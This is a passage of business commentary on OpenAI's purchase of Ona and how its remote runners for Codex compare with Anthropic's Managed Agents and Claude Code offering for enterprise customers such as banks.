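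OpenAI was slightly behind in the area that Ona covered. It had outlined its own executor for remote machines on 19 March, almost three weeks before Anthropic launched Managed Agents, so it is unlikely to have taken up the idea only because Anthropic had a product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor were all working on the same problem at the same time.

The deal is best understood as a way for OpenAI to join this move faster. Anthropic's strength with business customers probably made speed more valuable, but neither OpenAI nor Landgraf has said that a particular Anthropic product prompted the talks.

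The purchase arguably did more than help OpenAI keep up with competitors. It gave OpenAI runners that companies were already using. Anthropic's version for Claude Code came out two months after the deal was announced, is still in beta and leaves more of the work to the customer. OpenAI now has the stronger offer for a bank that wants a supplier to provide most of the system.

But Anthropic's option is better integrated for the bank's programmers. On the web, on a phone or in the terminal, they can choose the bank's own machines from the same menu as Anthropic's. Codex Cloud doesn't offer this choice, so a programmer who wants to run Codex on the bank's machines still has to start from Ona's dashboard or set up the connection herself.
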